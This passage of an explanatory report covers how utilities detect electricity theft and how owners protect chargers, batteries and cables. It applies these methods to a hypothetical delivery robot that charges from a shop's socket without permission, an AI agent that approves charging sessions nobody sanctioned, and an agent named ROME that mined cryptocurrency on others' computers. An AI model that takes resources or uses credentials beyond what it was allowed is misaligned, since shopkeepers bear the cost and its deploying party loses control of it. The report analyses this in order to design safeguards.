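The deploying party can respond to all of these things, and especially to penalties. It can also change every robot's behaviour at once with a software update, which no utility can do with its customers. Whether it does so depends on the cost. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robots makes three unauthorised draws a day, or about 1,100 a year, which is the upper limit calculated earlier for robots with clear instructions. If shopkeepers notice 2% of these draws, the deploying party will face about 22 penalties a year. At $500 each, the penalties would total $11,000 a year, and a $50,000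 software fix would take more than four years to pay for itself. At $5,000 each, the fix would pay for itself in less than six months.

The company could get the same result with smaller penalties if more of the draws were detected. At a detection rate of 20%, the $500 penalty would be enough. Detection is easier with robots than with altered meters, because a delivery robot in the street usually carries its company's name and the company can record every charge.

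The people who control those records can falsify them. In Puerto Rico, people with inside knowledge altered the meters to give false readings. An employee who could edit a robot's map of permitted sockets could likewise make every unauthorised draw look legitimate in the company's log. The shop's own meter would provide an independent check, but only if someone compared it with the log.

Heavy penalties could also discourage a company from looking for unauthorised draws. A company that expects to pay $5,000 for each one it finds in its own logs has a reason not to search them, so Former's remark about covering up incidents would apply here. A much lower penalty for draws that the company reports itself would give it a reason to look.

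## How do utilities detect power that is taken without payment?

Utilities rarely see anyone take electricity, so they look for signs of theft, such as a broken seal on a meter, a gap between the energy supplied to a district and the energy billed there, or a sudden change in a customer's readings. All of these can have innocent causes, so almost every method ends with a site visit.

### Inspections and seals

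The oldest method is to inspect the meter. Utilities seal a meter's cover, usually with a numbered tag that anyone opening the cover has to break. A meter reader can report a seal that is broken or whose number doesn't match the utility's records. A broken or mismatched seal shows that somebody opened the meter, but not who or why. Seals offer little protection against corrupt technicians, who often have a legitimate reason to open meters.

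Visits used to produce more leads on stolen power than any other source. In 2013 five British suppliers got 26% of their leads from meter readers, 21% from the firms that install and maintain meters, 24% from tip-offs, the police and others, and only 8% from data analysis. These figures come from *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), a paper about finding hidden AI chips by their electricity use. Parshall acknowledges that AI wrote the appendices, which contain these figures and most of the paper's other details about utilities, though they cite their sources.

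Smart meters need no monthly visit, so utilities depend more on data and tip-offs. UK Power Networks takes reports of theft by phone at all hours and passes them to the electricity supplier. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem (2025), cites figures indicating that suppliers investigate 37% of the leads from a national tip-off service and that 22% turn out to be theft. If the 22% refers to investigated leads, 100 tips produce about eight confirmed thefts. In a separate decision, Ofgem reports that engineers who find theft often hesitate to report it because they don't know whom to tell.

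Inspections alone can miss most theft. BC Hydro, the utility in British Columbia, recorded between 430 and 594 thefts a year before it installed smart meters. Parshall estimates from police files on cannabis growers that these were perhaps a tenth of the sites stealing power.

### Energy balance

An energy balance compares the energy entering part of a network with the energy billed there plus technical losses:

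unexplained energy = energy supplied − energy billed − technical losses

Suppose a transformer receives 50,000 kWh in a month, its customers are billed for 43,000 kWh, and engineers estimate technical losses at 2,000 kWh. That leaves 5,000 kWh unexplained, or 10% of the supply. Over 30 days, this is an average of about 7 kW.

The technical loss is usually the least reliable number in this sum, because engineers calculate it instead of measuring it. The heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current. If a wire carries 10 amperes for half an hour and 30 amperes for the next half hour, the average of the squares is 500. An engineer who knows only the average current, 20 amperes, would use 400 and underestimate the loss by a fifth. Parshall cites a study of 100 British smart meters in which calculations from half-hourly readings underestimated losses by 9% to 24%.

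Meters also have errors. The table shows how much of the 5,000 kWh could disappear if the errors all went the same way.

| Assumption | Unexplained energy |
|---|---|
| All figures are correct | 5,000 kWh |
| The transformer's meter reads 0.5% high | about 4,750 kWh |
| The loss estimate is 24% too low | about 4,370 kWh |
| All the customers' meters read 2% low | about 4,120 kWh |
| All three errors at once | about 3,240 kWh |

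The last two rows are pessimistic, because customers' meters don't normally all err in the same direction. If 100 similar meters have independent errors, the error in their total is only about a tenth as large as it would be if they all erred the same way. In this example, a lot of energy is missing under any assumption. But if the gap had been 500 kWh, these errors could have accounted for all of it.

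Even an exact balance would show the utility only which district to investigate, not who took the power. The missing 5,000 kWh might have gone to one site drawing 7 kW day and night, or to 20 households taking 250 kWh each. Some of it might have powered unmetered street lights, or a customer whose account was missing from the billing system.

Adding measuring points makes the districts smaller, but it costs money. BC Hydro planned to install 30,000 meters on transformers and feeders, the lines that carry power out from a substation. It settled for about 9,000 points, many of them on equipment it already had. Parshall calculated that this gave about six points per feeder, and that each feeder served an average of 1,300 customers. Field investigators then had to find the source of a gap.

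BC Hydro says its smart-meter programme cut theft by more than 80%. Theft had been declining since 2012, but the utility only began balancing its feeders in 2015, so balancing probably contributed little to the early part of the decline.

China's State Grid tracks losses by district, the area served by a single transformer, and considers a district normal if its total monthly loss is no more than 7%. The district in the example loses 7,000 of its 50,000 kWh, or 14%, so it would attract attention. Long or heavily loaded wires lose more energy, so one limit can't suit every district. In 2016, the company's branch in Jiangsu province began to set each district's limit from that district's calculated losses.

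A balance is also only as accurate as the billing data. At the end of 2025, only 57% of Nigeria's active electricity customers had meters, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Where a utility has to estimate how much customers without meters use, an error in the estimate looks the same as theft.

### Tamper alarms

A smart meter can alert the utility to events such as its cover opening or its supply failing, so the utility knows which meter to check without waiting for a visit. But a power cut, a faulty radio or an electrician at work can also set off an alarm, so utilities usually look for further signs, such as a fall in recorded use after the alarm.

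*Non-Technical Electricity Losses* (Carr and Thomson, 2022) describes a stricter approach for the worst offenders, in which the utility installs tamper-resistant meters and monitors them with alarms and cameras. This makes sense for a factory that uses as much electricity as hundreds of homes, but it would cost too much to do for every house.

Alarms can't help where there is no meter. Endesa (2026), a Spanish electricity company, reports that nearly 60% of the fraud cases it finds are direct connections by people with no contract. Alarms also failed to expose the altered meters in Puerto Rico, which seemed to work normally.

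### Learning from consumption data

Utilities can also look for suspicious patterns in meter readings. Early detection systems used rules written by experts, according to *The Challenge of Non-Technical Loss Detection using Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 survey. A rule might flag every account whose recorded use has halved since the same month last year. That would catch a household that has altered its meter, but it would also flag a family whose children have left home.

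A classifier is a program that learns from past cases how to sort new ones. To train it, a utility takes the readings of customers it has already inspected and labels each customer 1 if the inspectors found theft and 0 if they didn't. A very simple classifier might use only *d*, the fraction by which a customer's use has fallen in a year, and calculate a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = −4 + 6d

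A customer whose use fell by 10% gets a score of 0.03, and one whose use fell by 80% gets 0.69. Suppose inspectors found that the second customer had been abroad. The correct score is then 0, so the training program slightly lowers the numbers −4 and 6, which reduces the customer's score. It repeats such corrections many times across thousands of customers, until the scores stop improving. Researchers then test the classifier on customers it was not trained on, and the utility chooses a score above which it will investigate.

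Practical classifiers use hundreds of readings per customer and have far more numbers to adjust. The best-known public dataset for training them comes from State Grid. According to Zheng, Yang and colleagues, it covers the electricity use of 42,372 customers over 1,035 days, from January 2014 to October 2016. About 9% of these customers are labeled as thieves.

The same team used the data in *Wide and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Electricity-Theft Detection* (2018), which became a standard point of comparison. Honest customers' electricity use tends to follow a weekly pattern, and theft tends to disrupt it. Earlier methods treated a customer's readings as one long row of days, which made the weekly pattern hard to see. The team also arranged the readings in a grid with one week per row, so that all the Mondays form a column. The "deep" part of their system is a convolutional network,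 which moves a small window across the grid to find patterns. The "wide" part works on the original row, and the system combines the two.

Some recent research also uses information about how the grid is connected. *Spatio-Temporal Grid Intelligence* (2026) criticises earlier detectors for ignoring the grid. It combines a neural network that processes readings in time order with a graph neural network, which represents the grid as connected points. *Towards Intelligent Energy Security* (2026) takes a similar approach. Such a detector could take into account that a customer's use fell while losses rose on the local transformer. *Lightweight LSTM Model for Energy Theft Detection via Input Data Reduction* (2025) tries instead to reduce the computation needed for detection by giving the neural network less data.

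It is hard to tell from laboratory scores how well such detectors would work for a utility. Researchers have relied heavily on the State Grid data and on readings from an Irish smart-meter trial. The Irish data identify no thieves, so researchers typically simulate theft by altering honest customers' readings. A detector can score very well by recognising these alterations, but real thieves may behave differently. Customers in another country may also behave differently, so *Detecting Energy Theft in Different Regions* proposes a method for adapting a detector to a new region and tests it on both datasets.

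Results from inspections are more convincing. Smartgridsinfo (2021) reports that Endesa's distribution company found fraud in half of its inspections in 2020, twice the rate in 2017, when it began to introduce AI. The company also installed more sensors and smart meters in those years, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the AI.

### Why most alarms can be false

A theft detector can classify nearly every customer correctly and still be wrong about most of the customers it flags. This can happen when the base rate, the share of customers who steal, is low. Suppose 1,000 of a utility's 100,000 customers steal, and its detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the honest customers. It would flag 900 thieves and 4,950 honest customers.

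| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest customers | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged customers are thieves, or about 15%. The detector still classifies 95% of all customers correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would classify 99% of them correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a theft detector.

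Catching more thieves would barely help. If the detector caught 99% of them, about 17% of its alarms would be right. If it still caught 90% but wrongly flagged only 1% of honest customers, 48% would be right. The share of customers who steal matters as much. If 9% stole, as in the State Grid data, about 64% of the original detector's alarms would be right. A utility with less theft that bought the detector because of that result could find that a much smaller share of its alarms were right.

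Utilities don't know how common theft is. One estimate put the number of thefts in Britain at 801,000 over three years, but Ofgem reports that some in the industry think the true figure is much lower. British suppliers confirm about 17,000 thefts a year, around 6% of the estimated yearly average.

Published results from inspections are mostly better than 15%:

| Inspections | Share that found theft or another loss | Source |
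|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, Texas, visits to suspected thefts | 50–60% | Parshall |
| Endesa, 2020 | about 50% | Smartgridsinfo |
| A Brazilian utility, 400,000 results | about 33% | *Neighborhood Features Help Detecting Non-Technical Losses in Big Data Sets* (2016) |
| Endesa, tip-offs from the public, 2025 | about 27% | Endesa |
| British tip-off service | 22% | Ofgem |
| Endesa, all inspections, 2024 | about 17% | Endesa (2025) |
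| Greek network operator, large users in tourist areas | at least 17% | Parshall |

These rates don't contradict the calculation, because utilities usually discard weak alarms before sending anyone and visit the strongest cases first. A utility could raise its success rate by visiting only the most obvious cases, but it would miss more thieves. The rates in the table also count different things, since the Brazilian figure includes faults and errors as well as theft.

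Endesa says that AI doubled the success rate of its inspections, but in 2024 it found 71,000 frauds in about 428,000 inspections, a rate of about 17%, far below one in two. The company may have counted inspections differently in 2020, or become less selective as it made more of them. Tip-offs from the public had a success rate of about 20% in 2024, slightly higher than that of inspections as a whole.

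### Combining the methods

A utility can reduce false alarms by starting with an energy balance. Suppose the balance identifies a district with 100 customers, of whom 10 are stealing. The detector with the 5% error rate would flag nine of the thieves and four or five honest customers. About two thirds of its alarms would be right, compared with 15% when it was used on all customers, because the base rate of theft is 10% in this district instead of 1%.

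Utilities already narrow their search from a district to individual customers. In a 2026 Chinese case that Parshall describes, State Grid staff noticed unusually high losses in one transformer's district. They compared its customers' past readings, then sent a team with thermal and electrical instruments to check the wiring. *EnThM* (2026) proposes a more systematic version that verifies metering data at successive levels of the grid. It rejects a rival design, which gives every customer two meters, because of the cost.

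Combining methods works best when they have different weaknesses. A balance can reveal a connection that bypasses every meter, which an alarm can't, but it doesn't identify a particular meter as an alarm does. If two methods depend on the same readings, a false reading can cause errors in both.

### Inspectors' habits and innocent customers

A classifier trained on inspection results can learn the inspectors' habits along with the signs of theft. *Is Big Data Sufficient for a Reliable Detection of Non-Technical Losses?* (2017) gives the example of a large city by the sea and a small one inland. If most inspections take place on the coast, the classifier learns what theft looks like there. It may then misjudge people inland, who use electricity differently, and more data of the same kind won't fix this.

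The error can also reinforce itself. Inspectors visit the areas with the highest scores, find some theft there and add it to the training data, which raises those areas' scores again while other areas go uninspected. Using information about a customer's neighbourhood, as the Brazilian study does, may improve predictions, but it could also make an honest customer look suspicious because of the neighbours.

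A utility can correct for this by choosing some inspections at random. These inspections would give it an unbiased estimate of the share of customers who steal, and show it which thefts its detector is missing. Managers may see them as a waste, because if 1% of customers steal, 1,000 random inspections will find only about ten thieves.

False alarms can expose honest customers to police suspicion. The municipal utility in Sacramento, California, searched its customers' readings for high use and passed more than 33,000 tips to police looking for cannabis growers, according to Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025). Its analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain the high use. The threshold for suspicion fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023, about three times what an average American household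 uses.

EFF, a digital-rights organisation, published one customer's account of two police visits. On the first, an officer without a warrant pushed the customer's wheelchair aside to search the home. On the second, a deputy put a hand on a holstered gun and threatened an arrest. The customer had never grown cannabis. High use was also not a sign of theft in this programme, because the meters were recording it.

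The utility told the Sacramento Bee that the law required it to give police usage data on request for a specific investigation, Reason reports. That is a reasonable defence of handing over one suspect's records, but a weak defence of searching everyone's records to find suspects. A county judge ended the programme in 2025, ruling that it violated a state privacy law that bars utilities from disclosing customers' usage data, with narrow exceptions. EFF represents three of the people who sued.

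Detailed readings can show when people sleep, work and go on holiday, including people nobody suspects of theft. A utility has good reasons to collect readings, since it needs them to send bills and honest customers pay for theft, but it can look for theft without examining every household closely. An energy balance uses only totals, so the utility could use it to find districts with a large gap and examine individual readings only there. This would protect most customers' privacy and, as the earlier calculation shows, make the alarms more reliable. It would be less useful for thefts too small to show up in the balance.

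Some companies and regulators have tried to make false accusations less likely. The Nigerian company Netzence sells a monitor for power lines, and in its technical brief it treats an alert as a reason to investigate rather than a finding of theft. AllAfrica suggests that a trial of the device should report how many alerts inspectors confirm, how many are false and how many customers complain, though few utilities publish all three figures.

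In June 2025 Ofgem approved a service that checks the evidence in a suspected theft before a national investigation unit takes the case. A company can appeal if the service rejects its referral, but Ofgem's decision does not describe a similar appeal for the customer. Spain's regulator, the CNMC, has called for a fraud procedure with guarantees for the people involved.

A customer who wants to contest an accusation also needs to know what it was based on, which may be difficult to find out if the alarm came from AI. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) thinks few utilities could work out afterwards what information an AI system had used or why it acted as it did.

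### What the same methods would show about a machine

Utilities have plenty of experience with loads similar to a group of AI chips. Parshall calculates that 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, draw about 26 kW, as much as 20 American households. The lighting at a typical cannabis site that stole power in British Columbia drew 20 to 32 kW. If the chips were unmetered, they would add almost 19,000 kWh a month to the unexplained energy on their transformer, nearly four times the gap in the worked example.

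If the chips had their own meter, the balance would show no gap, but the meter's readings would look unusual. A customer's load factor is its average load divided by its peak load. A typical business, busy by day and quiet at night, has a load factor of about 0.5, while computers that run constantly have one close to 1. Among 796 buildings with an average load of at least 50 kW, Parshall found only six with a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month.

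False alarms are a problem here too, because nearly all meters are ordinary. Parshall tested a screen that flags a meter after a large and lasting rise in monthly use. It flagged 17 of 804 ordinary meters, or about 2%. The United States has roughly 20 million commercial meters, so the same rate would produce more than 400,000 false alarms. Also requiring a rise in load factor removed about three quarters of the false alarms, but the screen then missed many of the computing loads it had caught.

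An AI agent that takes computing time on servers that are already busy might not noticeably increase their power use. As with ROME's mining, the evidence would be in network traffic and records of what the servers were running.

A delivery robot that charges from a socket on a shop's wall is much harder for a utility to detect. A full charge takes about 1.4 kWh from the socket, including charging losses, so a robot that charged there every night would take about 42 kWh a month. An error of 0.5% in the transformer's meter is 250 kWh a month, about six times as much. The shop's meter would also record the energy the robot took, so none of it would appear as an unexplained loss.

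Looking for a sudden rise in load wouldn't help the utility detect a small draw either. Parshall compared meters at different levels of the network on a university campus in California and found remaining noise of 3.6 to 5.3 kW. Chips drawing 26 kW would stand out when switched on, but a robot charging at 1 kW would not.

The shop could detect this more easily with a small meter on the circuit for its outdoor socket. The meter would normally read zero at night, so a draw of 1 kW for an hour and a half would be obvious. It would record the time and the amount of energy, but not which machine took it.

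The robot's records could supply the rest of the evidence. The company that deployed it could apply an energy balance to the robot. Suppose the battery's sensors show that 9.4 kWh went into it during a week, and the company's chargers account for 8.1 kWh. The missing 1.3 kWh is about one full charge, and a 2% sensor error would explain only about 0.2 kWh of it. This balance concerns a single robot, whereas a balance for a district leaves the utility with 100 possible thieves. If the robot's log also shows that it was charging outside the shop when the socket's meter recorded the draw, the shopkeeper has good evidence of which machine took the power.

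## How are chargers, batteries and other scattered equipment protected?

A meter on the shop's outdoor socket would help the shopkeeper prove that a robot had taken power, but only afterwards. Owners of chargers, cables, batteries, solar panels and other valuable equipment spread over many unattended places have spent years trying to prevent theft. Most of the thieves they face are people who want something to sell, so some of their methods would not stop a machine that takes electricity for its own use.

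### Why guards cost too much

Suppose thieves hit each of a company's unattended sites about once in ten years and do $5,000 of damage each time. The expected loss is $500 per site a year. Guarding one site around the clock, at $20 an hour, would cost about $175,000 a year. Even a measure that stopped every theft would be worth buying only if it cost less than $500 per site a year.

An alarm is much cheaper than a guard, but a thief who can cut a cable in five minutes will be gone long before a patrol arrives from half an hour away.

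Thefts tend to cluster at a few sites, so protection can be concentrated there. *An evaluation of government/law enforcement interventions aimed at reducing metal theft* (Morgan, Hoare and Byron, 2015) cites research on Britain's railways in which half of all metal thefts happened at 3% of stations, and 63% of stations had none. If thefts from the imaginary company were as concentrated, each of its 30 worst sites would lose about $8,300 a year, enough to justify cameras or stronger cabinets. But the company would have to pick those sites in advance, and a site that thieves hit twice last year may have been hit by chance.

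The damage usually costs far more than the thief earns. *The £2,000 theft that cost £750,000*, a ResponseSource press release for an event about preventing metal theft, describes an extreme case in which repairs and interrupted business accounted for the difference.

### What thieves take

Rwanda's electricity utility recorded 190 cases of theft and vandalism in three years, or about one every six days, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). They cost it 299 million Rwandan francs, roughly $1,000 per case. Its spokesman said the other losses were much bigger, because the thefts cut off power to villages, health centres and traffic cameras. Thieves mostly took cables, followed by prepayment meters, which they stole as goods rather than tampered with. The utility recovered some of the cable, but most of that was fit only for scrap. Its response includes background checks on the technicians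 who work on its projects.

As copper prices have risen, electric-car chargers have become a common target for thieves. In November 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee heard that thieves were stealing cables from several sites every weekend (Ní Aodha, 2026, *EV charging cable theft 'becoming the norm' and costing tens of thousands*). Cable thieves have hit as many as 10% of charging stations in France and Poland, and Polish police now patrol chargers, according to Interia's *Złodzieje odkryli nową żyłę złota. Ładowarek do samochodów pilnuje policja*. Interia's *Nowa plaga kradzieży także w Polsce. Tną te kable na potęgę* puts the price of a replacement cable at about 15,000 zloty (roughly $4,000). If the stolen cable contained 5 kg of copper and a scrap dealer paid $8 a kilogram, the thief would earn $40. Thieves in the United States also strip copper from phone poles and streetlights (Ruwitch,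 2026, *Thieves are targeting the world's copper. This phone company is fighting back*).

Phone masts have backup batteries that keep them working in a power cut, when people may need their phones most. Lead batteries have some value as scrap, but lithium ones are worth more intact, because households can use them for backup power. In South Africa, where years of scheduled power cuts created demand for such batteries, the mobile operator Vodacom estimated around 2020 that theft and vandalism at its masts cost it more than 100 million rand (about $6 million) a year. Mobile operators have responded with reinforced enclosures, trackers and guards.

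Solar panels are also worth more intact. In 2008 The New York Times reported that a woman in Desert Hot Springs, California, had lost 16 panels from her roof in three burglaries, sometimes while she slept. Stolen panels were being sold online. At large solar farms, thieves also take the copper cable that connects the panels. Panels generate nothing at night, so an operator who monitors only output may not notice a theft until morning. Owners can record serial numbers, use bolts that need a special tool, and install cameras.

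### Barriers, marks, trackers and remote disabling

Physical hardening means making equipment harder to reach, open or remove. It slows theft, which helps if somebody is on the way. But thieves bring power tools to charging stations, according to Tech.eu's *Stealing EV cables is big business* (2026), and in Rwanda they have even stolen the devices meant to stop people climbing poles.

Owners can also leave less to steal. Many slower public chargers in Europe have only a socket, and drivers bring their own cables. This takes up some boot space and a little of the driver's time, and it isn't practical for the fastest chargers, whose cables are thick and heavy. The company Formula Space instead has a technology meant to make stolen copper more trouble than it is worth.

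Marking equipment with a code or a traceable liquid helps police prove where it came from. *Significantly fewer metal thefts recorded in London* (Margotin, 2025) reports that recorded metal thefts in England and Wales fell by 64% in the year to March 2024, to about 10,900. Thieves had been taking catalytic converters from cars, and the Home Office, the British interior ministry, said the fall might reflect police campaigns and vehicle owners' awareness of deterrents such as marking. This is weak evidence that marking works, because police were also breaking up organised gangs at the time. London's recorded thefts fell by 93% in a single year, which is so steep that a change in how police recorded them may have contributed.

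The evidence for trackers is better, but it comes from cars. In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (2013), Marco Gonzalez-Navarro studied Ford models that came with a hidden tracker in some Mexican states and not in others. Thefts of the cars with trackers fell by about half, though some thieves moved to states where the same models had none. Charging companies in Poland use GPS trackers, but a thief can strip a cable for its copper and discard the tracker.

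Remote disabling stops stolen equipment from working. For example, a battery can be designed to work only while it receives a valid signal from its owner. An engine immobiliser similarly stops a car from starting without the right key. In *The Engine Immobiliser* (2016), Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard estimated that immobilisers reduced car theft in the Netherlands by about 40%, even after accounting for thieves who switched to older cars. But a disabled battery still contains lead or other metals, so disabling it deters only people who want a working one.

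### Did Britain's resale rules reduce metal theft?

Most metal thieves need a buyer. The thieves that Brabenec and Montag studied in the Czech Republic had no use for metal except to sell it to a scrap yard. Britain tried to reduce theft by using this dependence on buyers.

From January to September 2012, police introduced Operation Tornado region by region across England and Wales. Scrap dealers who joined asked for identification at every cash sale and kept copies for a year. In December 2012 the government banned cash payments for scrap. The Scrap Metal Dealers Act 2013 came into force that October. It required every dealer to have a licence, check each seller's name and address, and keep records, and it allowed police and councils to inspect dealers' premises.

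The table shows how many thefts police recorded, according to the Home Office's *Scrap Metal Dealers Act 2013 Post Implementation Review* (2022). The last column counts thefts recorded by the railway police that damaged infrastructure, such as live cable.

| Year to March | All metal thefts, England and Wales | Infrastructure thefts recorded by railway police |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 62,075 | 488 |
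| 2014 | 42,074 | 296 |
| 2015 | 27,069 | 175 |
| 2017 | 13,075 | 77 |
| 2020 | 15,947 | 691 |

Total metal thefts fell by 74% in seven years, while robbery and vehicle crime rose. But an estimated 80,000 to 100,000 metal thefts took place in the year to March 2011, so a large part of the decline came before the Act.

Copper prices had also fallen from a peak in 2011, which made theft less profitable. To separate the two causes, Morgan and colleagues used the different starting dates of Operation Tornado. They counted thefts from electricity and telecoms networks, which fell from an average of 47 per region per month before the measures to 24 afterwards. After allowing for copper prices and trends in other theft, they credited the measures with about 14 of the 23 fewer thefts, and prices and other causes with the rest. The measures' contribution could plausibly have been as low as 6 or as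 high as 23.

Kirchmaier, Machin and colleagues (2020), in *Prices, Policing and Policy*, used railway police records and found that a 1% rise in scrap prices increased metal theft by more than 1%. Thefts fell sharply between October 2011 and the end of 2013, when they would have stayed roughly level if they had kept following prices as before. The team compared areas that joined Operation Tornado early with those that joined late, and estimated that the operation cut metal theft by 35%.

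Lower prices therefore explain part of the fall, but probably not most of it. The Act's effect is harder to judge because it made compulsory what many dealers had already agreed to do. Kirchmaier and colleagues found that thieves responded much less to prices once the Act was in force. Scrap dealers' turnover also fell by almost 20% relative to similar businesses, perhaps because they were buying less stolen metal or because the paperwork put off honest sellers. The recyclers' trade association, the BMRA, called it "complacent" to credit the fall in theft purely to the Act, and pointed to enforcement and lower prices.

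Scotland did not adopt the measures at the time, but comparing it with England and Wales doesn't show clearly whether they worked. Thefts from Scotland's energy networks rose in 2013, perhaps because some thieves had moved north, while the railway police recorded a similar fall in Scotland to the one in England and Wales. Evidence from St. Louis, Missouri, supports resale rules more clearly. After the city restricted anonymous cash sales of some metals, metal theft fell by 50% while burglary fell by 15%, and the effect remained after researchers allowed for copper prices.

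The rules have not kept theft low everywhere. Railway infrastructure thefts were higher in 2020 than before the Act, and total metal thefts rose to nearly 30,000 in the year to March 2023, mainly because of catalytic converter thefts and better recording. *Farmers warned of surge in scrap metal theft* (Dunn, 2026) reports that in November 2026 scrap prices were rising again and British farmers were being warned to tighten security. Police say that thieves now tend to take more metal at a time, so the value of each theft may also have changed, which the counts would not show.

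Honest dealers bear much of the cost. The government expected the Act to cost £48.4 million a year, with businesses paying £31.1 million of that. Travelling dealers need a separate licence for each council area they work in, which the Home Office acknowledges is a particular burden on Gypsy, Roma and Traveller communities.

The Home Office estimates the benefit at £90.5 million a year for the telecoms and utility industries alone, but this assumes that the Act caused the whole fall in theft. If we use the 30% reduction that Morgan and colleagues credited to all the measures together, these industries would save about £39 million, less than the Act costs. The same reduction in the full £228 million a year that metal theft was costing would save about £68 million. The Act was probably worth its cost, but by a smaller margin than the Home Office estimated.

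### What a charger checks before it supplies power

Another way to protect electricity is to check who is asking for it. Many public chargers do this with a card or an app. A newer method, Plug and Charge, lets the car identify itself. It is part of ISO 15118, an international standard for communication between electric cars and chargers.

Plug and Charge relies on pairs of digital keys. The car signs messages with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. A certificate is a file that links a public key to an identity and is signed by an organisation the charger trusts. When a driver takes out a charging contract, the provider issues a certificate for that contract, and the car stores it.

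A typical session goes like this:

1. The driver plugs in. A signal wire in the cable tells the charger that a car is connected, but the charger does not yet supply power.
2. The car and the charger set up an encrypted connection. The charger presents its own certificate, so that the car can check that it is genuine.
3. The car sends its contract certificate, which identifies the account that will pay.
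4. The charger replies with a random number, and the car signs it with its private key. The number is new each time, so a copy of an old reply would not work.
5. The charger checks the signature. It also checks that a trusted organisation issued the certificate and that it has not expired or been cancelled. The charging company can then confirm that the account is still valid.
6. The car and the charger agree on limits for the current and complete their safety checks. Only then does the charger switch on the power.

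Security researchers have criticised both the older and the newer methods. At a 2017 conference in Germany, Mathias Dalheimer showed that some charging cards identified customers only by a card number, so anyone who copied the number could charge at that customer's expense. Plug and Charge addresses this weakness because a car never has to reveal its private key.

In *Losing the Car Keys* (2019), Richard Baker and Ivan Martinovic found that the signals in a charging cable leak out as radio waves, which a nearby receiver can pick up, and that real chargers often sent them without encryption. The 2014 version of the ISO 15118 charging standard requires encryption for Plug and Charge but not for all other payment methods. The 2022 version requires encryption throughout and requires the car and charger to authenticate each other, but older equipment will remain in use for years. *Brokenwire*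 (2023), by Sebastian Köhler and colleagues, showed that radio interference can interrupt fast charging from a distance, though this would not give anyone free electricity.

A charger may also lose its connection to the company that runs it, and then it can't confirm that an account is still valid. The company must either turn away paying customers or supply some people who may not pay, and the second option can be cheaper.

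Authorisation also causes problems for people who are entitled to charge. A driver may need several apps or cards, and somebody without a smartphone or a bank card may be unable to charge at all. Plug and Charge avoids most of this for drivers whose cars support it, but it gives the charging company a record of where each contract holder charges.

### What an ordinary socket checks

A household socket supplies power to anything with the right plug. The circuit behind it normally has a breaker, which cuts the power if the current is too high, and may have a device that detects current leaking through a person or a fault. These protect against fire and electric shock but don't prevent theft. A robot that charges at 1 kW from an American 120-volt socket draws about 8 amperes, well below the 15 amperes a typical breaker allows.

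| Question | Plug and Charge | Household socket |
|---|---|---|
| Is something connected? | Checks before supplying power | Does not check |
| Who will pay? | Checks the contract certificate | Does not check |
| Is the account still valid? | Can check with the charging company | Does not check |
| Is the current safe? | Agrees on limits in advance | Cuts the power if a limit is exceeded |
| Did the deploying party allow this charge? | Does not check | Does not check |

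The last row matters for machines because a delivery robot with a valid contract could charge at a station that its deploying party had told it not to use. The charging company would still be paid, so it would have no reason to object. A charger can check that an account may buy power, but not why a particular machine is buying it. Limits on such charging have to come from the deploying party or from rules built into the robot.

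Many home chargers, like sockets, supply power without a check. Their owners leave them open to any car because the charger is on private land and using a card would be a nuisance.

### Which protections would stop a machine?

Many of these protections depend on the thief wanting to sell to a scrap dealer or fearing prison, so they would not deter the delivery robot.

| Protection | Person who sells stolen metal | Machine that uses the power itself | Cost to legitimate users |
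|---|---|---|---|
| Locked cover or cabinet | Slows the thief down | Stops a machine that can't open it | Staff need a key |
| Marking | Helps police trace the metal | No effect on electricity | Small |
| Alarm or tracker | Works if somebody arrives in time | Works if it also cuts the power | False alarms |
| Remote disabling | Leaves the scrap value intact | Makes a stolen battery useless | An error can disable a customer's battery |
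| Resale rules | Make the metal harder to sell | No effect | Paperwork for honest dealers |
| Authorisation | Does not protect the copper | Stops a machine without valid credentials | Drivers need an account |

Resale rules don't work against a robot that charges itself, because it uses up the electricity before anyone can ask where it came from. Nobody can mark electricity either, since a stolen kilowatt-hour in a battery is identical to a purchased one. Resale rules could still help if a person sent a robot to steal cable, or if an AI agent mined cryptocurrency on somebody else's computers, as ROME did. The coins are worth little until somebody spends or exchanges them, and an exchange can ask for identification, as a scrap dealer does.

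A lock works whatever the machine's goals are, and it can also change what the machine plans to do. In the earlier example, for a robot that ignored permission, using the shop's socket had an expected value of 9 and carrying on without a charge had an expected value of 4. Suppose the shopkeeper fits a locked cover that the robot has only a 5% chance of getting past. If trying to get past it carries the same risk of a penalty, the expected value of the attempt falls to 3.3, so the robot carries on without a charge.

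How strong a lock needs to be depends on the machine's physical abilities. A pavement robot without arms could not lift an unlocked flap, while a humanoid that can change its own battery could probably open a simple latch. Protections against human thieves offer some guidance, but a lock that relies on thieves' fear of being seen breaking it will be less effective against a robot.

Authorisation can also fail if the machine already holds valid credentials. An AI agent with access to its company's charging accounts could authorise a session that nobody at the company had approved. To prevent this, the company could give each robot its own contract with a low spending limit, valid only at certain stations. A thief who stole the robot's credentials would face the same limits.

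Even a cheap lock on the outdoor socket may cost the shopkeeper more than it saves, since a full charge every day is worth only about $67 a year. If staff used the socket twice a day and spent 30 seconds unlocking it each time, they would lose about six hours a year, worth about $120 at $20 an hour. An indoor switch would take only a second or two to use, and staff could leave it off whenever they didn't need the socket, so that a robot couldn't draw power from it.

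## What limits can be built into the robot?

The party that deploys a robot pays for the limits built into it, whereas a lock on an outdoor socket makes the shopkeeper pay to keep out somebody else's machine. The simplest limits need no AI. Others use a language model to interpret rules or check plans, so they can cover situations that nobody listed in advance, but they are less predictable.

### Lists, boundaries and logs

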